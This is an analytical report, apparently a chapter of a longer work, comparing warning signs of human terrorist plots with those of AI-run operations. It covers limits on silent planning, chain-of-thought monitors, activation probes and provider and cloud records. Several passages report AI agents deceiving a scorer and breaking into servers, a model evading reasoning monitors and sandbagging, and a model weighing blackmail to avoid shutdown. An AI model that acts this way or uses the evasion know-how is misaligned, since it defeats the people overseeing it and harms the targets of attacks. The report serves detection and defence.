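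*Sequencing Terrorists' Precursor Behaviors* (Smith, Gruenewald and colleagues, 2021) later dated 2,354 preparatory acts in 272 incidents up to 2016. Of these acts, 44% fell in the final month, compared with 72% in the 60 cases, so the timing depends heavily on which incidents researchers include. The median planning cycle was 108 days and the median number of known preparatory acts was three, so police would have had about three chances to notice a typical plot.

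Most lone attackers tell other people about their beliefs or plans, which can expose them even though they have no accomplices to call or meet. Gill, Horgan and Deckert (2014), in *Bombing Alone*, studied 119 people who had carried out or planned attacks alone. Other people knew of the attacker's extremist ideology in 79% of cases, family or friends knew that he intended a terrorist act in 64%, and others knew details of the preparations in 58%.

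Schuurman, Bakker and colleagues (2018), in *Lone Actor Terrorist Attack Planning and Preparation*, found similar habits in 55 lone attackers. Only 26% were known to have taken measures to keep the plot secret, and most of those who hid nothing stored their weapons at home. The researchers attribute this to inexperience, carelessness and a desire for infamy. The audience for leaks varies with the attacker's ideology. According to the British defence think tank RUSI (2016), friends and family received 45% of the leaks by religiously inspired attackers but only 18% of those by right-wing attackers, who were more likely to post online.

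### What the human figures leave out

All these researchers studied only known attackers or plotters. The database behind the US timing figures draws mainly on federal court records, so it misses any plot that was abandoned before anyone noticed. Schuurman's team ranked Gill's 119 cases by how much was known about the attackers' preparations, took the 43 best-documented and added 12 others. Attackers who told many people leave more witnesses to interview, so this selection probably inflates the share who told anyone.

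The figures are also uncertain because the records have gaps. Schuurman and colleagues confirmed that 38% of the attackers had visited their target beforehand but had no information on another 29%, so the true share could be anywhere from 38% to 67%. They also warn that attackers who do keep their plans secret, such as Anders Breivik in Norway, are among the most dangerous.

A sign that is common among attackers may also be common among everyone else. *The Base Rate Study* (Clemmow, Schumann and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 2,108 members of the public using questions from research on lone attackers. Of the 706 who answered the sensitive questions directly, 12.8% had expressed a desire to hurt others and 19.6% had looked at an extremist group's propaganda. About a third of Schuurman's lone attackers had told someone that they wanted to commit an unspecified attack. If we treat that as roughly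 equivalent to expressing a desire to hurt others, which is generous, the likelihood ratio is only about 2.6 (33/12.8).

Case studies can make such signs look stronger than they are. *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack* (Amman, Kupper and Meloy, 2026) applied an 18-item checklist of warning indicators to the man who attacked a Pittsburgh synagogue in 2018 and found 13 of them (72%). A study of one attacker can't show how many people would score 13 and never hurt anyone.

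### Planning without text, in notes and through searches

Most people can't plan a complicated attack without writing something down, asking someone or looking something up. An AI operator can plan within the model's own computation, in written notes, or by consulting outside sources. Each method leaves a different trace, visible to different people.

A language model can do some planning without leaving any text to read. It produces its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token takes one pass of calculation through the network, and the intermediate results can't be read like a sentence. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) tested how far ahead a model can plan in a single pass. They gave the model a map with several paths of equal length leading out from one point, named the far end of one path, and asked for the first stop along it. Because all the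 paths look alike from the start, the model has to trace the whole path, and a longer path requires more steps.

After training on the puzzles, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B could solve them up to a depth of five steps. Models trained at that depth could solve puzzles of up to eight steps. GPT-5.4 reached seven after seeing a few examples, with its written reasoning switched off. Models taught to write out each step needed very little training to solve puzzles of twenty steps, the longest in the study.

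These limits could be too high or too low. A model passed at a given depth if it did detectably better than guessing, which is a low bar. But Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which small models managed at least 15 steps after practising on easier puzzles, so the limit seems to be on what models discover by themselves during training. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) also found that models' internal states mainly support the next few steps of their reasoning and contain little of a longer plan.

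A step in a puzzle is not equivalent to a step in an attack, so this evidence doesn't give a maximum length for a hidden plot. It does suggest that current models are unlikely to plan a long intrusion from start to finish without writing anything. But an agent may not need such a plan. If it chooses each action after seeing the result of the last, there is no complete plan to find.

Some research models would weaken the limit. They feed an internal state back into the network as the next "thought" and write text only when they answer. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling for Latent Reasoning Models* (2025) credits a model called COCONUT with pioneering this method and attributes its appeal to efficiency, since most words in a written chain of thought add little. *Rethinking Fixed-Horizon Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports that in the standard design, the model takes a preset number of silent steps before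 it answers, although stopping earlier sometimes gives a better result. If developers built their leading models this way, those models could make long plans without writing any of them down.

Today's agents usually write a chain of thought, and many also keep files of notes. This can be a fuller record of planning than any human plotter leaves. But only the provider can read it, or the principal if the model runs on the principal's own computers. An outside analyst can't see it unless one of them shares it, and even then, the text may not be reliable.

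When an agent uses a search engine or opens a website, another company has a record of the request. The agent may make fewer such requests than a human plotter would, because its model already has a great deal of general knowledge from training. It still has to look up anything recent or particular to the target, such as which software a company installed last month. Investigators can learn more about a plot from those searches than from general questions, but customers, journalists and job applicants also look up companies.

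### An operation stage by stage

The table lists the stages in their usual order and compares the traces a human leaves with what an AI operator can do unobserved.

| Stage | What a human leaves behind | What an AI can do within the model or on private machines | What still requires outside contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forming intent | Remarks to friends and family, online posts, a manifesto | All of it | Instructions from a principal, if there is one |
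| Research | Searches, downloads, questions to people with expertise | Draw on general knowledge from training and on saved documents | Looking up recent or target-specific facts |
| Recruitment | Approaches to possible accomplices, some of whom refuse or go to the police | Start more copies, if it controls enough computers | Renting more computers, or persuading a person to help |
| Acquisition | Purchases, thefts, bank withdrawals | Write its own software | Obtaining accounts, credentials, servers or physical goods |
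| Rehearsal | Weapons practice, trial runs | Practise repeatedly on a private copy of the target's software | Checking whether the real target behaves like the copy |
| Reconnaissance | Visits to the target, photographs, questions about security | Infer likely weaknesses from information it already has | Examining the real target |
| Staging (putting people and tools in place) | A rented room, a parked vehicle, equipment stored nearby | Prepare tools on its own machines | Placing tools or access where they can reach the target |
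| Execution | The attack itself | Choose each next action | Every action that affects the target |

When an AI plans internally, forming intent, research, recruitment and rehearsal lose most of their warning signs. In human plots, ordinary people have the best chance of noticing something during these stages. Schuurman and colleagues cite research finding that law enforcement or the public made the initial discovery in more than 80% of foiled attacks against American targets between 1999 and 2009. A friend who hears a threat or a recruit who refuses can call the police. A new copy of a model has no friend to hear a threat, and although it may refuse a task, it won't necessarily report it.

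Fewer warning signs disappear when a person directs the AI. That person may still boast to friends, post threats or ask for advice, and Gill's figures give some reason to expect this. But those figures come from people who intended to commit violence themselves, and someone who delegates an attack to software may feel less need to talk about it. When an AI acts without instructions, even its intent may be very recent. The agents in the Hugging Face case set out to pass a test, so searching their earlier history for a grievance would have been pointless.

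Acquisition falls in between. Software costs an AI operator nothing but computing time, while purchases and human helpers leave records with other people.

### When silence stops reassuring

Analysts also learn from signs that don't appear. If *p* is the share of plots that show a sign and *q* is the share of innocent cases that show it, the sign's absence changes the odds of a plot like this:

**odds after silence = odds before × (1 − p) / (1 − q)**

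Suppose a sign, such as telling a friend about the attack, appears in 60% of human plots and 1% of innocent cases. Its absence multiplies the odds of a plot by 0.40/0.99, or about 0.40. If it appears in only 5% of AI plots, its absence multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. The table starts from odds of 1 to 100.

| | Human plot | AI plot |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing the sign multiplies the odds by | 60 | 5 |
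| Not seeing it multiplies them by | 0.40 | 0.96 |
| Odds after one missing sign | 1 to 248 | 1 to 104 |
| Odds after three missing signs, if independent | about 1 to 1,500 | 1 to 113 |

An analyst who looks for three such signs in a human suspect and finds none has good reason to move on to someone else, but learns almost nothing from the same search when the operator is an AI. An AI operator will rarely show such a sign, though one that does appear is still worth following up because it makes a plot five times as likely.

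The analyst may not know whether to expect a human or an AI plot. If the two are equally likely beforehand, a missing sign multiplies the overall odds of a plot by about 0.68. Because the sign is missing in 95% of AI plots but only 40% of human ones, about 70% of the plots without it would be AI plots. An analyst using a checklist designed for people would therefore rule out human suspects, and a growing share of the remaining danger would come from AI operators that the checklist can't be used to assess.

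The 60% and 5% are illustrative, because nobody has a sample of AI plots large enough to measure the real figures. The human figure is probably too favourable. The absence of a report is informative only if someone would have noticed the sign and reported it. Family or friends knew of the intent in 64% of Gill's cases, but if they told the police in only a quarter of those cases, the police would hear about 16% of plots. If the police also received false reports about 1% of innocent people, hearing nothing would multiply the odds of a plot by 0.85. The three signs are also unlikely to be independent, because a person who hides one thing tends to hide the rest.

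### How much warning time is left

If planning takes minutes and leaves no visible signs, the time between the first warning sign and the attack could almost disappear. Human plotters take a median of 108 days, much of it spent learning, meeting and finding what they need, and an AI operator can cut most of that time. The agents that attacked Hugging Face went from their first request for help to running commands on the company's machines in less than three days.

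However, an AI can't learn the target's current state by thinking alone. It can infer which passwords people tend to choose, but it can't know whether one works until it tries it. It can practise on a private copy of a program, but the real system may have a different version, extra defences or an administrator working late. Resolving each uncertainty requires contact with the target or with someone who knows about it, and that contact can leave a record. Even after finding credentials, those agents had to use them on Hugging Face's own servers.

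The counterargument seems right that some signs will remain, but defenders may not be able to use them in time. A defender's margin is the time from the first visible sign to the damage, minus the time it takes to notice the sign, judge it and act. If a human plot becomes visible 30 days before the attack and the authorities need two days to respond, they have 28 days to spare. If an AI operator starts probing its target 12 hours before the damage, the same authorities are a day and a half too late. A team that could respond in one hour would have 11 hours to spare. OpenAI's six-hour response on 19 July would have been fast enough for the Hugging Face attack if someone had raised the alarm on the first day.

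The surviving signs are also among the noisiest. Computers connected to the internet receive hostile probes constantly, and Reworr and Volkov's honeypot recorded roughly one hacking attempt a second. One more probe of such a computer has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so it doesn't justify a warning. Analysts get much better evidence from contact that few outsiders would have reason to make, such as an attempt to use a stolen credential or a connection to a system that only a handful of employees use. Early warning of an AI operator will therefore require records from inside likely targets, which intelligence agencies often don't have.

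Attacks in the physical world leave more time for detection. An AI operator that needs a vehicle, a laboratory or a person at a particular address has to wait for deliveries and for people to decide, however quickly it plans. For those parts of an operation, the weeks or months that human operators take may still be a reasonable guide.

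## Can a model's written reasoning replace the lost warning signs?

An AI operator's chain of thought, the text its model writes while it reasons, could replace some of the warning signs that disappear when it plans alone. Someone reading it live might learn of a plan before the operator first probes a target. When one of OpenAI's agents came across the message board in July 2026, it wrote "We've found other agents!", according to Wijk and colleagues. At the time, however, OpenAI mainly monitored the reasoning of agents its staff used for coding, rather than those in training and tests.

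### Why hard tasks leave readable text

A model produces each token in a single pass, during which results move only from earlier layers to later ones. To use a late layer's result in an early layer, the model has to write it down as a token and read it in the next pass. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that any long enough chain of dependent steps must therefore pass through the text, which serves as the model's working memory. Most people similarly need to write down intermediate results when they multiply two six-digit numbers.

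Korbak and colleagues distinguish this necessity from a propensity to think out loud. On an easy task, a model may write out its reasoning from habit, which training could change. On a task too hard to do silently, it has to write something, but it may still write only the harmless-looking part of its reasoning. It is also unclear whether the most serious harms need difficult reasoning, though Korbak and colleagues think many do, especially those that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection.

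Models can be candid in their written reasoning because developers mostly train them by rewarding a good final result, however the model reached it. This puts little direct pressure on the reasoning to look harmless. Korbak and colleagues cite models that wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" when they misbehaved. OpenAI found that the agents in the July attack were also highly explicit in their reasoning about trying to deceive the scorer.

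Developers could lose this advantage without meaning to. If they reward reasoning for looking acceptable, it may stop reflecting how the model reaches its decisions. If they reward only results, but at a much larger scale than now, the text may drift from readable English. Models that reason in internal states might not need to write out their reasoning. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) therefore proposes tracking legibility (whether a reader can follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer). *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) adds that developers need to test what harm a model could do without writing any reasoning.

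### How it differs from a plotter's diary

A chain of thought is comparable to a diary in which a plotter sets out what he means to do, but it has some advantages. A plotter can carry out his attack just as well without a diary, whereas a model may be unable to do a hard task without writing out its reasoning. Police also usually find a diary only when they search the home of someone they already suspect, while a program can read a chain of thought seconds after the model writes it.

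A chain of thought also differs from a diary because it belongs to a single run, while a diary is kept by one person whose old entries help a reader interpret the new ones. A new version of the model may write less or in a different style, so analysts would have to check again how much its text reveals.

Plans for an attack also stand out in a diary, because most of a diarist's life has nothing to do with attacks. But an AI agent authorised to test a company's defences may write about breaking into servers all day. Its reasoning could look much like an intruder's and may never mention whether the company agreed to the test.

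### What monitors caught in 2025 and 2026

A monitor is a program, usually another language model, that reads the reasoning and flags signs of misbehaviour. Early results were encouraging. In an experiment that METR (2025) set out to replicate, two of Google's Gemini models could not evade a monitor on hard tasks without becoming significantly less accurate.

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable widely available model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is less likely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning.

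OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the tests behind this conclusion. Astra did a task, and a monitor running on GPT-5.6 Sol answered a question about what Astra had done. In some tests, the researchers added a hint to the task and asked the monitor whether the hint had influenced Astra's answer. In others, they asked which steps Astra had taken or whether it had cheated. The monitor saw Astra's reasoning, its actions or both.

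OpenAI's score multiplies the share of true cases the monitor caught by the share of innocent cases it cleared. A monitor that caught 90% and cleared 80% would score 0.72, and one that flagged everything would score zero.

When the monitor saw only the reasoning, it scored lower on Astra than on Sol for most text lengths, mainly because Astra wrote less, and sometimes almost nothing. The gap mostly closed when OpenAI compared longer texts of equal length, but not in every test. In one set of health questions, the researchers' changes to the question affected Astra's answers, but the justification in its reasoning looked independent of those changes. When the monitor saw only actions, it did better on Astra than on Sol, partly because Astra was worse at hiding one kind of violation.

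Other tests measured how well the models could control their written reasoning or do without it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran two of them.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Obeying instructions about the form of its reasoning (OpenAI, texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Obeying instructions about the form of its reasoning (AISI) | 48% | 93% |
| Length of maths problem solved half the time without written reasoning (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
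| Deliberate underperformance that a monitor of the reasoning caught, when the model had instructions to evade it (OpenAI) | nearly 100% | under 11% |

A model that can follow a harmless instruction about the form of its written reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters, may also be able to control what that reasoning gives away. Models can sometimes act without revealing their purpose in their written reasoning.

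The length of each maths problem is the time a human would take to solve it. Astra's figure is more than eight times Sol's, though AISI warns that it may be too high if some of the problems were in Astra's training data. Competition maths differs from attack planning, but a jump this large means the limits on silent planning found in older models are a poor guide to newer ones.

The last row of the table shows how quickly the absence of an alarm can lose its value as evidence of innocence. Suppose a monitor raises a false alarm on 1% of innocent cases. If it catches 99% of guilty cases, the absence of an alarm divides the odds of misbehaviour by about 100. If it catches 11%, no alarm multiplies the odds by 0.89/0.99, or about 0.90, which is almost no reassurance. An alarm would still multiply the odds by 11 at that lower catch rate.

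The argument from necessity, that a model must write out difficult reasoning, has held up better. OpenAI gave Astra programming work and told it to solve maths problems on the side without a monitor noticing. Astra needed between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve these problems, so it could not solve them without writing out its reasoning. A monitor that saw both its reasoning and its actions caught it every time. An operation that requires long, difficult reasoning may therefore still be visible to someone who can see all of the model's reasoning and actions.

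OpenAI stresses that most of the evidence of evasion comes from tests in which it told Astra to evade, and that Astra respects security limits more often than Sol. The first point should be less reassuring to an analyst than to a developer, because a hostile principal may well give the same instruction. Part of the evidence for the second point comes from a monitor, which raised 34 serious flags on Astra and 73 on Sol in a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks. Astra's count may be lower because it behaved better, because the monitor missed more of what it did, or both.

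OpenAI is still investigating why Astra has so much control over its reasoning, and is "quite confident" that changes in architecture are not the cause. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that reuses the same layers to do more computation before each token. Several safety experts told Fortune they feared other companies would take the technique further until nobody could read a model's reasoning. One of them, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

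### What activations add

A model's activations are the numbers its layers compute to produce each token. Someone who could interpret them might see reasoning that the model never wrote down. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 paper on Anthropic's Claude models, presents a tool for this called the Jacobian lens. For each token in the vocabulary, the researchers calculate which pattern of activations makes the model more likely, on average across 1,000 texts, to produce that token now or later. They then rank the tokens by how strong their patterns are at a given moment. The resulting list of words may include concepts the model is using but never mentions.

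In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an office assistant with email access. It read that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the assistant down that day. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed "leverage", "threat" and "survival", along with "fake" and "fictional". The researchers then removed the patterns for "fake" and similar words. The model now wrote that the scenario was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and blackmail attempts rose from none to 13 in 180 runs. Recognizing the test had evidently helped to restrain the model.

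The lens also revealed aims that developers had deliberately trained into two models. One had learned to cheat on coding tasks, and the lens showed words such as "secretly" and "trick" when it received ordinary coding requests. These words were almost absent in a normal version of the model. The other had a hidden aim of pleasing a biased scoring system, and the lens showed "reward" and "bias" even when the question had nothing to do with either. Analysts have no comparable way to detect a human suspect's hidden aims while he talks about something else.

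This is still a long way from detecting a plan, because a list of words gives no target or date and, as the researchers acknowledge, doesn't show how the concepts fit together. The unmodified Sonnet 4.5 attempted blackmail in none of its 180 runs, so "leverage" was evidence that the model had noticed an opportunity but poor evidence that it would act on it. The researchers don't claim that all hostile reasoning would show up in the lens, and they suspect that a well-practised behaviour might not. They also can't predict which tasks will use the patterns the lens reads, and they couldn't interpret some of the lists.

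The paper also does not establish a usable false alarm rate. The test of the cheating model used 40 coding prompts. Even if a normal model had produced no false alarms on those prompts, its true rate could be as high as 7%, or 70,000 false alarms in a million harmless requests. The researchers also chose which words to count knowing what was wrong with the two models, which an analyst looking for an unknown plot would not know.

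### Who can read the reasoning

Only whoever runs a model can read its full reasoning as it appears or record its activations, and for most commercial models that is the provider. Customers may get a summary, but in AISI's tests of Astra, up to 80% of the summaries were missing from long simulated hacking runs. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so it had to compare Astra with an older model instead.

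At OpenAI's offices, Wijk and colleagues were allowed to read raw reasoning from the July attack, in transcripts that the agents had altered in places. OpenAI let them publish only thirty verbatim excerpts. All these outsiders had the company's cooperation. An intelligence service without that cooperation would see none of this text, and the provider's usage records would show how much an account had used a model but not what the model was planning.

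A provider that reads its model's reasoning could act quickly. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags a worrying sign, and expects them to pause the activity if they can't confirm a false alarm within another 30 minutes. These are targets, though. OpenAI also claims that its monitoring would have given more than a day's warning of the Hugging Face break-in, but this has not been independently confirmed, and checking it was outside the scope of Wijk and colleagues' investigation.

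If the operator runs a model with public weights on its own computers, there is no provider to ask. An intelligence service could download the same weights, test how candid the model's reasoning usually is, and apply the Jacobian lens to its own copy. This would show how the model tends to behave, but not what it was planning in a particular run.

If police seized the operator's computer and found saved transcripts, they could run the text through the same weights and largely reconstruct the activations. This would mostly help a prosecution, although it might also warn of other runs that were still active. Police can't seize a foreign state's machines, so if the model runs on those, an intelligence service would have to break into them or recruit someone with access before it could read any of the model's reasoning.

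## What do compute, cloud and API records show about an AI operator?

Outside investigators usually can't read an AI operator's reasoning, but that reasoning has to run on a computer, and using the computer can leave records. Most operators use a model that its provider runs. Their software sends requests through the provider's API (application programming interface) with a secret key that identifies the account to bill, so the provider records which account used the model, when and how much. Companies that rent out computers or supply their electricity keep comparable records. These records are metadata, like the phone records that analysts use to follow people.

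### Computing as a bodily need

Analysts could treat computing as a need that an AI operator can't avoid, as a person can't avoid eating. A model has to do billions of calculations for every word it writes. Copies of a model don't need sleep or long-standing relationships, but each needs a share of a chip for as long as it runs. The chips are expensive, and they have owners, occupy buildings and draw power. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) consider an AI system that tries to acquire more computing so it can copy itself, as a computer worm does. They suggest checking that everyone who gets access to computing is a legitimate legal entity, which would stop such a system from renting machines in its own name.

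A need is useful to an analyst only if meeting it leaves records that the analyst can get and a hostile customer's records differ from everyone else's. Police don't look for terrorists in grocery records, for example, because everyone buys food. Similarly, millions of lawful users need the same chips as a hostile AI operator, and the operator may be using computing that someone else pays for.

### Who keeps which records

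Four kinds of company may hold records of an AI operator's computing. In the table, a GPU is the type of chip that runs most models, and a GPU-hour is one hour's use of one such chip. Identity calls are requests to check a credential or find out what it permits. A flow is a record of when two internet addresses exchanged data and how much they exchanged.

| Holder | What it records | Patterns this could show | How long it usually keeps the records |
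|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Accounts, payments, tokens per hour, parallel sessions and often the text itself | Many sessions that start together, more output than anyone could read, one payer behind several accounts | Billing records for years, text for days or weeks unless a safety system flags it |
| Cloud firm | GPU-hours, machine launches, identity calls, outbound data | GPUs busy day and night, machines launched in batches, one credential tried on many services | Billing records for years, activity logs often for about three months unless the customer saves them |
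| Network carrier | Flows | Regular contact with a model provider, bulk transfers out of a victim's network | Days to months, or longer where the law requires it |
| Electricity supplier | Load at each meter | A heavy load that hardly varies between day and night | Years |

These periods are rough because they vary by company, contract and country. Some business customers arrange for a model provider to keep none of their text. The most detailed records generally disappear first.

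Some useful traces last only minutes. In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tested a program that looks for unapproved agents on company computers. Many model providers receive their traffic through delivery networks that also serve unrelated companies, so an internet address alone doesn't identify the provider. The program could identify the provider only during the one to five minutes that the computer kept the provider's name in a temporary cache. An agent that ran intermittently showed up in about one scan in three.

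### What a thousand agents would consume

To generate one token, a model does about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each active parameter. The active parameters are the learned numbers that the model uses for that token. Suppose 1,000 agents each write 50 tokens a second, using a model with 100 billion active parameters:

**1,000 × 50 × (2 × 10¹¹) = 10¹⁶ operations a second**

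A modern GPU has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. When it generates text, it may reach only 20% of that, because it spends much of its time fetching numbers from memory. To run 10¹⁶ operations a second, the group would need 10¹⁶ / (0.2 × 10¹⁵) = 50 GPUs. At 700 watts each, they would draw 35 kilowatts, or 35 watts per agent, which is less than half the power a resting human body uses.

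Agents also need computing to read files, web pages and the results of their own commands, and each input token takes roughly as many operations as an output token. If the agents read ten new tokens for every one they wrote, they would need 11 times as much computing as for writing alone, or 550 GPUs and 385 kilowatts. This estimate is probably too high, because GPUs process input more efficiently than output and real agents spend part of their time waiting for tools. Cooling and the rest of the servers would need additional power.

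In September 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, put the largest operating AI data centre at about 946 megawatts. The 50 GPUs would account for one part in 27,000 of that, and the 550 GPUs for one part in about 2,500, so an electricity supplier that meters the whole site could never notice them. If the operator kept 50 GPUs of its own in a small building, the meter would show a steady load equal to that of about 30 American homes. But a small business with its own servers, a cryptocurrency miner or an indoor cannabis farm could produce the same reading.

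A network carrier would do little better. At about four bytes per token, the thousand agents write 200 kilobytes a second, which is less than one high-definition video stream. Formatting and the material the agents read could multiply this many times, but the total would still be ordinary traffic for a business. Stolen data is easier to see. Anthropic reports that one criminal group took more than a terabyte from a technology company, and the agents would need 58 days to write one terabyte of text.

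A cloud firm would have a record of the group because it would bill them for 1,200 GPU-hours a day, but many ordinary AI companies rent as much. The model provider is in the best position to spot an AI operator, because it would see 180 million tokens of output an hour. Someone who reads 250 words a minute gets through about 20,000 tokens an hour, and a single agent writing without a break would produce nine times that. The provider could be confident that no person was reading everything the account produced, but the same is true of many lawful customers.

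### Telling heavy use from hostile use

Unusually heavy use may be an accident. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* describes a case from the security company Mandiant in which an accounting agent got stuck in a loop. It made more than 15,000 API calls in less than an hour and ran up about $50,000 in charges. That is more than four calls a second, similar to the peak rate Anthropic reported for the GTG-1002 espionage campaign. A provider could not have told the two apart by request rate alone.

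It is better to compare an account with its own history than with other accounts. If a small firm's API key normally makes 200 calls a day in office hours and then makes 20,000 overnight, the firm may have started using a new product, its agent may be stuck, or a thief may have the key. The change justifies phoning the customer, who can usually say which it is.

A provider can also use request volume to decide whose text to examine. Suppose 200 of its million accounts are hostile, and a rule based on that volume flags half of the hostile accounts and 0.5% of the rest. It would flag 100 hostile accounts and about 5,000 lawful ones, so only about 2% of the flagged accounts would be hostile. If a program then scanned the text from the flagged accounts, correctly classifying 90% of the hostile ones and misclassifying 1% of the lawful ones, 90 hostile accounts and about 50 lawful ones would remain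 flagged.

These rates are invented, and the second is optimistic because the lawful accounts that the usage rule flags probably include companies that test other companies' defences, whose text would look more hostile than the average customer's. The usage rule would also miss half of the hostile accounts. Still, the example shows that a weak sign can be worth collecting, because it spares the provider from examining the text of the other 995,000 accounts.

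### What providers have found

Model providers' reports are the best public evidence that their records can expose AI-run operations. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) described a large extortion operation run with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and a report on GTG-1002 followed in November 2025. Anthropic later analysed 832 accounts it had banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It had identified them through automated safeguards and its own investigations, and selected them from a larger set of banned accounts because they came with enough detail to study.

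Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, GTG-10007, Chinese-speaking operators targeted about 50 organisations. Thirteen of their agents collected documents from websites, including public US military sites, on a fixed schedule that continued while the operators were away. Other agents searched security products for flaws, making thousands of calls to a decompiler, which turns finished software back into something like its source code. Long runs of these calls dominated the record of the agents' tool use. No person works like this, so timing and tool use could have shown that agents were doing the work.

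Anthropic also reports that the operators were probably in the Chinese city of Changsha, that two were computing undergraduates, and that one was applying for an offensive hacking job at a security company. It doesn't explain how it learned this. The details could not have come from usage figures, so they most likely came from what the operators typed or uploaded.

GTG-20006, a Russian espionage group, used agents to monitor whether security products had detected its malware and to rebuild it when they had. Scheduled jobs renewed stolen access automatically. The human operator mainly revised the instructions that guided these workflows. The times of those revisions may therefore be a better guide to the operator's working day than anything the agents did, but only the provider or the operator's own computer would have a record of them.

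Some of the clearest regularities came from a commercial influence operation. An account that Anthropic traced to LKM Company, a French advertising agency, produced at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages for about 70 fake news websites. Every request specified the same output structure, exact length limits, and three or four internal links. The owner of these seemingly independent sites had registered the domains within ten weeks and hosted them together. Anthropic could connect all 70 sites to one account by combining the web records with its own.

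These reports are weaker evidence about how well detection works. Anthropic rarely says which record first drew its attention to an operation. In one case, it says that a group investigating the Russian mercenary company Wagner tipped it off to an account producing propaganda in the Central African Republic. The reports cover only operations that Anthropic caught, so they give no estimate of how many it missed, and they don't give the number of innocent customers its systems flagged. A provider also has a commercial reason to appear vigilant. The cases do show that a provider can reconstruct an AI-run operation in great detail once it knows which account to examine.

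Anthropic also warns that the sophistication of an attack no longer indicates who is behind it. In its cases, a lone activist and a state espionage service ran similar campaigns, each against many victims at once. Investigators can no longer infer a large team from a complex operation, so they need account and payment records to know how many people were involved.

### Stolen keys

Account and payment records are misleading if the account belongs to a victim. According to Anthropic, a thief can resell stolen AI credentials, use them to run attacks at someone else's expense, and make those attacks look like the owner's activity.

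In spring 2026 a French-speaking activist, GTG-50029, ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. The activist switched among several of them, so the requests mixed with those of the rightful owners. The campaign targeted 42 organisations and broke into at least 14. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack others. Another group, GTG-50020, switched to a victim's keys automatically as soon as it obtained them.

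When an AI operator uses stolen keys, payment records lead to a victim. But if a task stops under one account and continues under another with the same targets and notes, a provider that can see both accounts has good reason to connect them. The second account's owner can then work out when the theft must have happened.

Thieves no longer need to find API keys themselves. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Bitsight found stolen keys powering an autonomous hacking tool on sale in criminal forums. A single break-in can also expose many customers' keys. In October 2026 an intruder got into an old system at OpenCode, which makes software for AI agents. The company warned 1.4% of one service's users that the intruder might have their keys for other companies' models.

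Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* reports that the security company Safeguard told customers to check their usage and billing reports for sudden increases, unfamiliar models and unexplained charges. The customer is often best placed to notice a theft, since it knows what it meant to buy. Safeguard also warned against assuming that a key is safe because nothing looks odd. A large company might not notice a thief who uses little compared with the company itself.

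### Resellers, private machines and divided work

A reseller buys access to a model and sells it on, so the provider may see hundreds of customers as one busy account. Canale and Soulis describe several such intermediaries. Aggregators sell hundreds of models through a single service, and relays offer a provider's model under an unrelated web address. Many agents can switch routes by changing a single setting.

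Some resellers are legitimate businesses with customer records that investigators can request. Others are criminal, and Anthropic found that fraudulent resellers run on stolen keys, replacing each one when its allowance is used up. One group, GTG-50021, advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model and stole their login details. In a case like that, customers are wrong about which model they used, and an investigator who asked Anthropic for records of those requests would find none.

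If an operator runs a model with public weights on rented GPUs, the cloud firm still knows the customer and the hours of use, but it normally has no token count or text. If the operator uses its own machines, requests to the model stay on site. An investigator is then left with the electricity bill, the hardware purchase, and whatever the agents do to the outside world.

The operator may also divide its work among providers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company increasingly found hostile users who appeared to rely on several models. One operation, probably Russian, used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for other companies' video generators. The 2026 report of the same title adds that such users may use different models at different stages of their work. Each provider would then hold only part of the record, as OpenAI and Hugging Face did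 in July 2026 until they compared credentials.

### Identifying the customer

Egan and Heim propose "know your customer" rules, similar to those for banks, for companies that rent out computing. The provider would verify a customer's registration, directors and ultimate owners, ask roughly what the computing was for, and report high-risk customers to the government. It would not need to look at the customer's data. Cloud firms already count chip-hours for billing and can convert them into a total number of operations.

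The full checks would apply only above a threshold, which Egan and Heim suggest setting near the amount of computing used to train GPT-4. Their proposal addresses the training of powerful models and leaves out the running of finished ones. The thousand agents in the earlier example would take 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years, to reach a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Such a scheme could reveal who was building a dangerous model but would not help find a group of agents using one.

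Customers might also split a large job into pieces below the threshold, as some bank customers did when US banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000. Egan and Heim propose that providers share information to catch this, and mention private set intersection, which lets two companies find the customers they have in common without showing each other the rest of their lists. It could also help detect AI operations split across providers, but it finds only matching entries, so it would miss a customer who used a different name and card with each provider.

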